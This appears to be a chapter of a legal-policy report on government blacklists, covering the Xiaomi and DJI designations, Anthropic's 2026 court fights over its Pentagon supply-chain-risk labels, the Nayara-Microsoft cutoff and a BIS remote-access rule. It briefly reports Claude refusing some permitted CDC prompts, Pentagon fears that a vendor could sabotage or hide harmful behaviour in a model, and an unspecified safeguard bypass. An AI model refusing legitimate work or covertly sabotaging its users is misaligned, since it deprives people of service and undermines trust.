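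## Pentagon designations and a sudden export order: Xiaomi in 2021, Anthropic in 2026

The Treasury and Commerce Departments have procedures, though slow ones, for removing companies from their lists. The Pentagon has excluded companies under laws that provide less process for removal, and once simply announced an exclusion on social media, so most corrections have come from judges. In 2021 two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, got off a Pentagon list in under five months. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has fought the Pentagon in two courts since March 2026 and has won in only one.

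### Xiaomi and Luokung

On January 14, 2021, the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, and Luokung, a digital mapping company, as "Communist Chinese military companies". The law behind the list covered companies owned by, controlled by, or affiliated with China's armed forces. A presidential order barred Americans from investing in listed companies.

Xiaomi and three of its shareholders sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On March 12, Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*. He found the evidence insufficient, according to Wiley's *D.C. District Court Blocks Xiaomi Designation as "Communist Chinese Military Company"* (2021).

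The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a Chinese government award to its founder, Lei Jun, for service to socialism. Contreras observed that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the leaders of an infant formula company. He also read "affiliated" narrowly, to mean effective control by the military or common ownership with it, and neither the investments nor the award came close to showing either.

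The ruling came three days before the investment ban was due to apply to Xiaomi. On March 14, OFAC confirmed that Americans could keep trading Xiaomi's shares, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop the designation, and the court set it aside on May 25, just over four months after the listing. Luokung won its own injunction from Contreras on May 5. President Biden replaced the list in early June, and neither company was on the new one.

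Xiaomi won because Judge Contreras could examine the evidence, which judges cannot do for Entity List decisions. BIS justified listing Zhipu in one sentence, on the grounds that the company's AI research helped modernize China's military. That reasoning somewhat resembles the argument that failed against Xiaomi. BIS may have had much better evidence against Zhipu, but Zhipu cannot make a judge review it.

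### Why Hesai and DJI lost in 2025

The laser sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI had a harder time because Congress had changed the law. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense act created the current list of Chinese military companies, which also covers "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can qualify by knowingly receiving Chinese government assistance through science and technology programs that military planners started, so the Pentagon doesn't have to show that the Chinese army controls it.

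DJI's case shows how much difference it makes to see the evidence before being listed. The Pentagon's public evidence included a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". Like Lei Jun's award, the status doesn't seem very exclusive, but it came with tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI denied ever receiving assistance through it. Garcia dismissed the denial as an assertion by DJI's lawyers and held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI was getting the money. If the Pentagon had shown DJI the article before listing it, DJI could have responded with its financial accounts.

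The Pentagon first put DJI on the list in October 2022, without warning. DJI petitioned for removal, but the Pentagon refused and relisted it in January 2024, again without warning. DJI then sued and lost in September 2025.

DJI won one point on appeal in August 2026. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, and the trial judge had pieced one together from other parts of the report. Garcia ruled that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the agency's own reasons, and the reasons in the hidden text might have been entirely different. The trial judge must now consider the secret explanation and may decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

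Hesai lost its court challenge in July 2025. The judge relied partly on an article that suggested a link between Hesai and a state company founded to supply the Chinese military with electronics. The Pentagon had left the article out of its official record until three weeks after Hesai asked the court to rule in its favor, and blamed the omission on an "administrative error", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

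The appeals court reversed that decision 13 months later because Hesai had received no notice or chance to reply. The Pentagon argued that the lack of notice had done no harm, since Hesai had not said what it would have submitted. Garcia answered that a company can't tailor its reply to evidence it hasn't seen, and that the court could not presume a reply would have made no difference. The Ninth Circuit was less generous to the Oregon charity, which lost because the judges thought better notice would not have helped it. This difference could decide the outcome for a company listed by mistake.

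The Pentagon published a new version of the list in June 2026 that still includes both companies, DJI partly on new grounds. Since 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company. The Pentagon must also make additions and deletions at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). A company can therefore win a lawsuit over one year's listing and be listed again the next year for different reasons.

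Companies can still successfully challenge their listing under the broader definition. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for others. He found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). He compared the label to a scarlet letter that warns others to keep away (*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2026).

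### Anthropic's deadline

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the meeting in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat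 the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed. Agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said the decision was final.

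Some agencies complied the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform. Neither post included instructions for how Anthropic could contest the decision.

### Two laws, two designations

The Pentagon completed the paperwork over the next few days. It used two separate laws, which sent Anthropic to two different courts:

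| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 National Defense Authorization Act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product the government uses |
| Chance to respond beforehand | None in the statute | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent |
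| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| First ruling | Blocked on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one earlier reported use of either of these laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) described the 60-day petition to the D.C. Circuit, which Anthropic filed on March 9, the same day it sued in San Francisco.

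On March 4, Anthropic received two letters, one for each designation, both dated March 3. The section 3252 letter took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon. It stated that Anthropic's products posed a supply-chain risk and that milder measures would not work, but it did not give the facts behind that conclusion. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until March 19, ten days after it had gone to court.

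The Pentagon reconsidered at least the section 4713 designation but left it in place. Anthropic had received the decision by June 4, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Three months is quick compared with an OFAC petition, but Anthropic remained excluded the whole time.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon's main reasons appear in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after the two announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaves during a military operation. He considered the two restrictions an attempt to gain a veto over operations, and described Anthropic as increasingly hostile in the press. He also objected that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their contract allowed. In court, he supported the veto claim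 by citing a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception.

These concerns have some merit. A commander would not want to phone a software company for permission during a missile attack, and a supplier that objects to some lawful uses might build its objections into the next model. Even Lawfare's analysis, which argued that the designation exceeded the law, accepted that Claude raised some concerns about reliability from the government's perspective. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

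Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. According to its evidence, which the government did not rebut, a model does not change once installed on military systems, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. Anthropic defended the two restrictions by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI surveillance could go far beyond what existing law was written to address. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

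The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. Testing can't rule this out, because nobody can try every possible prompt. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' AI models, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic.

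Lin concluded that the designation had depended on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. An hour's meeting with engineers might have been enough. Anthropic had three days' warning that a designation might be coming, more than DJI ever got. But it could not use the time to correct the mistake, because nobody had told it that the Pentagon believed Anthropic could control Claude remotely.

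The section 3252 procedure has safeguards that might have caught the error, but the Pentagon did not follow them. Its own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

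### Why the courts disagreed

Lin blocked both announcements and the section 3252 designation on March 26, four weeks after the posts. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

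Lin gave her full ruling on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company due process. On due process she relied heavily on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier. She found that the label damaged Anthropic's reputation and that the orders took away its right to compete for government work. The government therefore had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply unless it showed a specific need for urgency, which it had not done. Nor could secrecy explain the lack of notice, because the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

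She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage by an adversary. Openly insisting on contract terms is quite different, and treating every difficult negotiator as a potential saboteur would leave the law's limits with very little meaning.

Hesai had remained listed despite its victory, but Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and barred the government from enforcing the orders, because the errors concerned the substance of the decision as well as the procedure. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She also refused to delay the injunction by a week, noting that the government had already complied with her earlier order for five months.

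The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the one that had not persuaded Lin. He held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that Hegseth had not violated the 2018 act or the Constitution.

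The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. Section 4713 has the words "any person" where section 3252 has "adversary", so under that section the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. The judges also differed over how far to trust the military. Katsas's approach has an advantage, since judges know little about weapons systems and a wrong guess could get people killed. But Lin did not need military expertise to ask whether Anthropic could log in to the Pentagon's copy of Claude, which was a factual question with an undisputed answer.

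Critics have mainly objected to how broadly the majority read the 2018 act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but its members would be subject to the rule.

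On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also claimed that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents. It may well have meant *Hesai*, since other judges of the court had decided that case only five weeks before Katsas's ruling.

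The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In early December 2026, Anthropic appears to be free of the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Either designation is enough to exclude Anthropic from military work, so its victory in San Francisco did not let it return.

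### Could Anthropic have lost its compute?

Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's supply of compute as well as its sales. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Renting chips to Anthropic is a "commercial activity", so under the post's wording, each company had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Losing all three suppliers would have stopped most of Anthropic's training and much of its service to customers.

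The formal designations were much narrower. They restrict what the Pentagon and its contractors obtain from Anthropic for military work, not what Anthropic buys from them. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported that government lawyers told Lin contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that reading, Amazon could sell cloud services to the Pentagon while renting chips to Anthropic.

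But Hegseth never withdrew the broader order. The government admitted that no statute authorized it and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin suggested that the government settle the matter by agreeing to an injunction against that part of the post, but its lawyer refused and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it. The threat to Anthropic's compute therefore lasted from February 27 until her injunction on March 26.

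None of the three cloud companies appears to have cut Anthropic off during those four weeks. Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of compute, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it, so the cloud companies had strong reasons to wait for clarification. Some of Anthropic's customers were more nervous. More than 100 businesses contacted it about the orders, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

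A small developer would have been in much greater danger. If a startup spent $500,000 a year with a provider whose military contracts were worth hundreds of millions, the provider's lawyers would probably advise closing the account the same day. AWS's standard terms would allow this, since they permit immediate termination to comply with a government request. The startup would have to find chips elsewhere, though it could later argue that the government had compelled the provider to act. A public order naming the customer is about the strongest evidence available for that claim.

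The Pentagon could have avoided the problem by stating in one sentence that contractors may continue to supply Anthropic and do other civilian business with it. OFAC published similar guidance 36 days after it sanctioned Tornado Cash. The Pentagon offered its narrower reading only in court. The cloud companies' lawyers could find it there but could not be sure that Hegseth would stand by it.

### The June order on foreign users

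On June 12, 2026, the government restricted Anthropic again, this time with an export order that stopped foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its compute, but customers lost access to the models.

Export law can apply to software that never leaves the country, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. An order based on nationality can therefore affect a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a company in Toronto. Cloud accounts don't normally show their users' citizenship, so a supplier that can't tell who is foreign may have to cut off customers the order doesn't cover.

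The order concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards. It reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's compute, owns part of the company and sells access to Claude, and the warning reportedly prompted the order. Amazon was well placed to notice a problem, and a provider that learns of a serious danger should report it. But smaller developers may wonder whether their providers would contact them before reporting a problem.

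The security argument for acting at once is strong. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before it released an earlier Mythos model in April for defensive cybersecurity work, so both sides understood how sensitive these models were. Anyone who learns a working bypass can use it within minutes, and the harm may be irreversible, while a customer who loses access for a few days can usually recover. Giving every customer a hearing first would have defeated the purpose of acting at once.

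The objection is that nationality has little to do with the danger. A bypass works just as well for an American criminal, and most foreign users presumably had no interest in it. Repairing the safeguard, or switching off the risky abilities for everyone, would address the problem more directly without affecting other uses. That was a realistic alternative only if Anthropic could have done it quickly enough.

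Customers who lost access under the restriction, which has since ended, faced a different problem from a company listed by mistake. The government had not accused any of them individually, so they had no accusation to rebut. A hospital abroad that relied on one of the models could argue only that it deserved an exception.

### Decisions without a petition

A government can exclude a company without offering it a way to petition against the decision. Trump gave no official address for objections in his post, and Hegseth declared the matter closed in his. The Pentagon's later letter offered an appeal, but only against the section 3252 designation. Nobody at the Pentagon had the power to reconsider the President's order to the other agencies.

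The companies that went to court got results faster than most petitioners do. Xiaomi won an injunction 57 days after its listing and Anthropic won one 27 days after the posts, while the gold trader Goetz waited 15 months for OFAC's first answer. Both companies could afford excellent lawyers and had judges who could examine the evidence.

A petition is therefore most valuable to a company that cannot use the courts. A startup in Nairobi that loses a model or a cloud account because of an American order may have no constitutional claim, and a lawsuit in Washington could cost more than its annual revenue. If the order names only its supplier, the startup may not be able to find out which official to petition.

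## Providers applying government rules: Nayara Energy and the 2026 remote-access rule

When BIS lists a company or the President orders agencies to drop a supplier, the company at least knows that a government made the decision. In a mixed case, the provider itself has to work out whether a government's rule bars it from serving a particular customer. Microsoft had to do this in July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned one of its Indian customers, the oil refiner Nayara Energy. Companies that rent out advanced AI chips abroad now have to do it too, under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

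### Nayara loses its email and data

Nayara runs a refinery in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and WorldECR (2025) reported that this stake was the main reason the EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025.

By July 28, Microsoft had stopped serving Nayara. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, and the company could not access its own data, although it had paid for its licenses in full. Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut it off without discussion or notice (Business Standard, 2025). The company turned to the Indian firm Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

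Nayara had bigger problems than losing Microsoft's services. Shipowners wanted to end their contracts with Nayara, which ran its refinery at as little as 70% of capacity that month, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Halts All Services to Nayara Refinery Amid EU Sanctions*. These companies were all reacting to the same sanctions, and each had to judge for itself how broadly the sanctions applied.

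### What Microsoft said the law required

Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly which law required the cut-off. Press reports said it acted to comply with the EU sanctions, but it did not answer WorldECR's questions. Its statement after the dispute, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), mentioned only "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity".

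Nayara argued that no American or Indian law required the cut-off (Oladimeji, 2025, *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy*). That is probably right, but it leaves open whether EU law did. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and anyone else who does business at least partly there. An Indian subsidiary of an American company serving an Indian customer from India would normally fall outside them. But if Microsoft stored some of Nayara's data in Europe, or ran part of the service through a European subsidiary, EU law could have applied to that part. Microsoft hasn't said whether it did either.

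The EU had sanctioned Nayara by name, so the case was not a false positive in the usual sense. If Microsoft made a mistake, it was about how far the law reached, and a provider can make that mistake even when it knows exactly who its customer is.

Microsoft had moved much more slowly a year earlier. An EU sanctions package of December 2023 required companies to stop supplying certain products and technology to Russia by March 20, 2024. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services vendor says* (2024) reports that Microsoft postponed the ban and began disconnecting Russian corporate customers only in July, which gave them about seven months to prepare. The measures against Nayara reportedly included an asset freeze, which normally applies at once, so Microsoft had more reason to hurry, but it could still have called Nayara on the day it acted.

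### How Nayara got its services back

Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect one side of a contract until arbitrators decide the dispute. Nayara asked the court to make Microsoft keep providing services in the meantime. Nobody appeared for Microsoft on July 28, according to the court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav heard Nayara's lawyers and issued a notice requiring Microsoft to respond.

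Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the next hearing. According to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Nayara no longer needed an interim order, but its lawyers asked the judge, Kaurav, to keep the main application alive. Kaurav thought this inappropriate now that the services were back. He let Nayara withdraw the petition and return to court if it had further trouble.

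The judge never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract or whether EU law excused it, although Nayara later announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favor. He considered an application to modify his order on August 6, in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd* (2025), but neither company disputed the point at issue.

The lawsuit probably led Microsoft to restore the service. Microsoft acted within two days of the court's notice, while the EU sanctions were still in place. Another possible explanation is that European officials told Microsoft it could continue, since the company said it was talking to them. The court did not issue a ruling, so the next customer in Nayara's position has no judgment to rely on.

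Few AI developers could apply as much pressure as Nayara, which had a signed contract, a local Microsoft subsidiary to sue and a claim that the country's fuel supply was at risk. Nayara could also partly replace the services it lost. Its lawyers told the judge that it was "immensely prejudiced", but after the dispute it reported "no disruption to business continuity", according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Rediff could take over a refinery's email in a few days, but a developer that loses a thousand AI chips in the middle of a training run can't replace them so easily.

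### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule is meant to close a gap in American export controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, even outside China, as BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). These companies could still rent such chips in a third country, because BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

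BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely leaves that position unchanged and regulates the chips instead. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea.

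The owner or operator of a data center that already has its chips must also apply for a license if the data center starts providing significant computing power to a covered company. BIS can require this even though no chips move, because export law treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item as a transfer. The only broad exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store.

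"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

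The threshold is far below the largest AI training clusters, which have more than 100,000 chips, but well above what most small startups rent. It applies to either a single data center or several linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to compute for covered "companies", in the plural, and advises operators to consider keeping these companies separate from other customers. If BIS adds these companies' compute together, a startup that rents only 100 chips could push a data center over the limit.

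BIS will review license applications case by case. That is better for customers than the rule for Zhipu, to whose suppliers BIS refuses licenses by default, but it gives providers little idea whether BIS will approve an application.

The rule took effect on the day of publication, November 19. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS would hurt both the provider and its customer, and a cautious provider might close the account in January.

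Providers had no opportunity to raise such problems in advance because BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a company that wants it changed may have to persuade officials outside BIS.

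It makes sense to have providers do the checking, because BIS could not examine every customer of every foreign data center, while the operators already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. Without some check, a Chinese military supplier could use a subsidiary in Singapore to rent chips it can't legally buy. But an innocent company with a complicated ownership history may look much the same on paper.

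### A startup in Singapore, a data center in Malaysia

Suppose a startup in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100 chips from a data center in Malaysia for a year. A company in Hangzhou used to own 60% of the startup but has sold shares and now owns 30%. The founders say they control the business, but the Hangzhou company can veto some major decisions, and a commercial database still lists it as the parent. The data center's operator sees the database entry, asks a few questions and turns the startup down.

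The data center made this decision, though it will probably tell the startup that American law required it. BIS has never heard of the startup. The rule requires "robust due diligence" into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the covered countries, which could include a 30% stake. But the license requirement applies only if the startup or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A data center that thinks it must refuse any customer with ownership it has to investigate will turn away customers it could lawfully serve.

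The startup has several places to turn, but none of them has to decide whether it has a Chinese parent:

| Where it could go | What it could ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The data center | A second look at its share register and voting agreements | The data center can ignore the request |
| The database company | A correction | Other databases may have copied the error |
| BIS, through a removal request | Nothing | The startup isn't on a list, so there is no entry to remove |
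| BIS, through a license | Permission for the rental | The data center or another party that transfers the chips has to apply |
| BIS, through an advisory opinion | A view on whether the rule applies | The data center can still refuse |
| A US court | An order against BIS | BIS has made no decision about the startup |
| A Malaysian court | Enforcement of a contract | There may be no contract yet |

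A license would let the startup use the chips if the data center were willing to apply. BIS might return the application because the rental didn't need a license, and the startup could show that answer to other providers. But a granted license would not clear the startup's name, and the next data center might treat it as confirmation that the startup was Chinese.

An American court would be unlikely to help the startup, which has no property in the United States on which to base a due process claim. Congress has also excluded export controls from ordinary judicial review. The startup could argue that BIS exceeded its powers. In support of his bill to let BIS control remote access, Senator Dave McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" under current law, as quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*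 (2026). BIS can answer that its new rule controls chips, not access. Either way, the argument challenges the whole rule and would not establish who owns the startup.

In Malaysia the startup would be worse off than Nayara was in India. Nayara already had a contract and wanted a judge to keep it in force. A new customer usually has no right to make a company do business with it. Even an existing customer's contract may let the data center refuse any service that could break export law.

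The startup's best option may be to avoid the question of ownership by renting fewer chips. If it rented 700, their total would be about 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold. Training would take roughly 43% longer if speed depended only on the number of chips. But this would work only if the data center had few other customers from the covered countries, or if BIS counted each customer separately.

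### Why providers refuse too many customers

BIS may hold the Malaysian data center responsible if it wrongly accepts a customer, but a wrong refusal mostly harms the customer.

A simple calculation shows how strong an incentive for overcompliance this can be. Suppose the data center charges $2 an hour for each chip, so the startup would bring in about $17.5 million a year, of which $4 million is profit. If the startup does turn out to have a Chinese parent, the data center might lose access to American chips, at a cost of perhaps $500 million. On these numbers, it should refuse if it sees more than a 0.8% chance that the startup is covered:

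$4 million ÷ $500 million = 0.8%

The provider would therefore turn away a startup it considered 99% likely to be telling the truth. If it could rent the chips to someone else within two weeks, refusing would cost it only about $670,000 in lost rent, and it should refuse even at a risk of little more than 0.1%. The calculation leaves out the startup's loss.

These figures overstate the danger, because BIS might never discover a violation and because the rule requires "knowledge". In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but a 1% suspicion falls far short of that. If the data center thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of being punished for serving a covered customer, it could accept customers with up to an 8% chance of being covered. That limit would still exclude many innocent companies.

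The penalties are serious enough to make lawyers cautious. In 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Chinese-made chips could lead to imprisonment, fines or loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The 2026 rule raises the possibility of adding foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List, which BIS can do without proving that they broke the law. A Malaysian data center without an American parent has particular reason to worry, because the same rule requires a license to send it advanced chips, and it may not want to antagonize the agency that decides whether to grant one.

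Vague guidance makes providers more cautious. In May 2026 BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using their chips "until further notice", but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined "bona fide operators". A company that can't tell whether it qualifies may drop customers with Chinese connections as an easy way to look respectable. GitHub had been similarly cautious when it removed the accounts of Tornado Cash developers whom OFAC had not named.

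Providers have reasons to resist overcompliance. They earn money by renting out chips, and an idle chip loses value quickly. The threshold also helps, because a customer big enough to trigger the rule by itself is probably worth a few hours of a lawyer's time. At $2 an hour each, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year. Refusals can also damage a provider's reputation. Microsoft sells to businesses all over India, and after the Nayara dispute it emphasized its commitment to "all its customers in India and worldwide".

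Providers can also ask BIS for official advice, and it has answered questions about cloud computing since 2009. In a 2014 opinion, it found that letting customers use software online without downloading it was not an export. Until then, a careful company might have worried about every foreign user. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow rapidly.

This reply is stronger for questions about what the law means that many companies want answered than for the question of who controls one startup. Latham & Watkins describe BIS's cloud opinions as specific to their facts, so an answer about one company's shareholders would be of little use to another company. The data center would have to disclose its doubts to its regulator and hold the chips while it waited, for a customer it could replace. It might well do so for a contract worth $17.5 million a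 year, but probably not for one worth $200,000, even though a small customer could still matter if BIS adds customers together.

Commercial screening is cheaper than official advice but more likely to produce mistakes. Even before the new rule, Latham & Watkins suggested that cloud companies consider checking their customers' locations and internet addresses. Such a check could flag the Singapore startup because one of its engineers logged in while visiting family in Hangzhou. The engineer could easily explain this if the data center told the startup why it had refused service.

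## Laws that make private firms give reasons: EU hosting rules and UK bank accounts

A data center that turns away a startup because of a mistaken ownership record usually doesn't have to say why, and standard cloud contracts don't promise reasons either. Some laws do require private firms to give reasons. The European Union requires hosting companies to explain certain restrictions, and the United Kingdom requires banks to explain most closures of accounts opened since late April 2026.

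### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, applies to hosting services, which store information at a customer's request. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, gives cloud computing as an example, and *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, also lists cloud providers as hosts. The law protects companies and individuals in the EU, wherever the provider has its headquarters, so a startup in Lyon could rely on it against an American provider but a startup in Nairobi could not.

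The duty arises when a host removes content or suspends an account on the ground that the customer's information is illegal or violates the host's terms. The host must then send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement has to cover:

- the facts the host relied on;
- any use of automated tools to detect the problem or make the decision;
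- the law or contract term at issue, and why the information violates it;
- the ways to contest the decision.

SSLMate would have learned far more from such a statement than from anything Google sent it. Another article of the DSA would have helped too, since it requires providers to give customers a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

Customers can enforce these duties in court. In fall 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, posted criticism on X of a proposed EU law on child abuse material. Other users then had trouble finding Mekić's account, which X had apparently dropped from its search suggestions without notice to Mekić. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X at first sent only a general reply. In January 2024 X admitted that it had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation.

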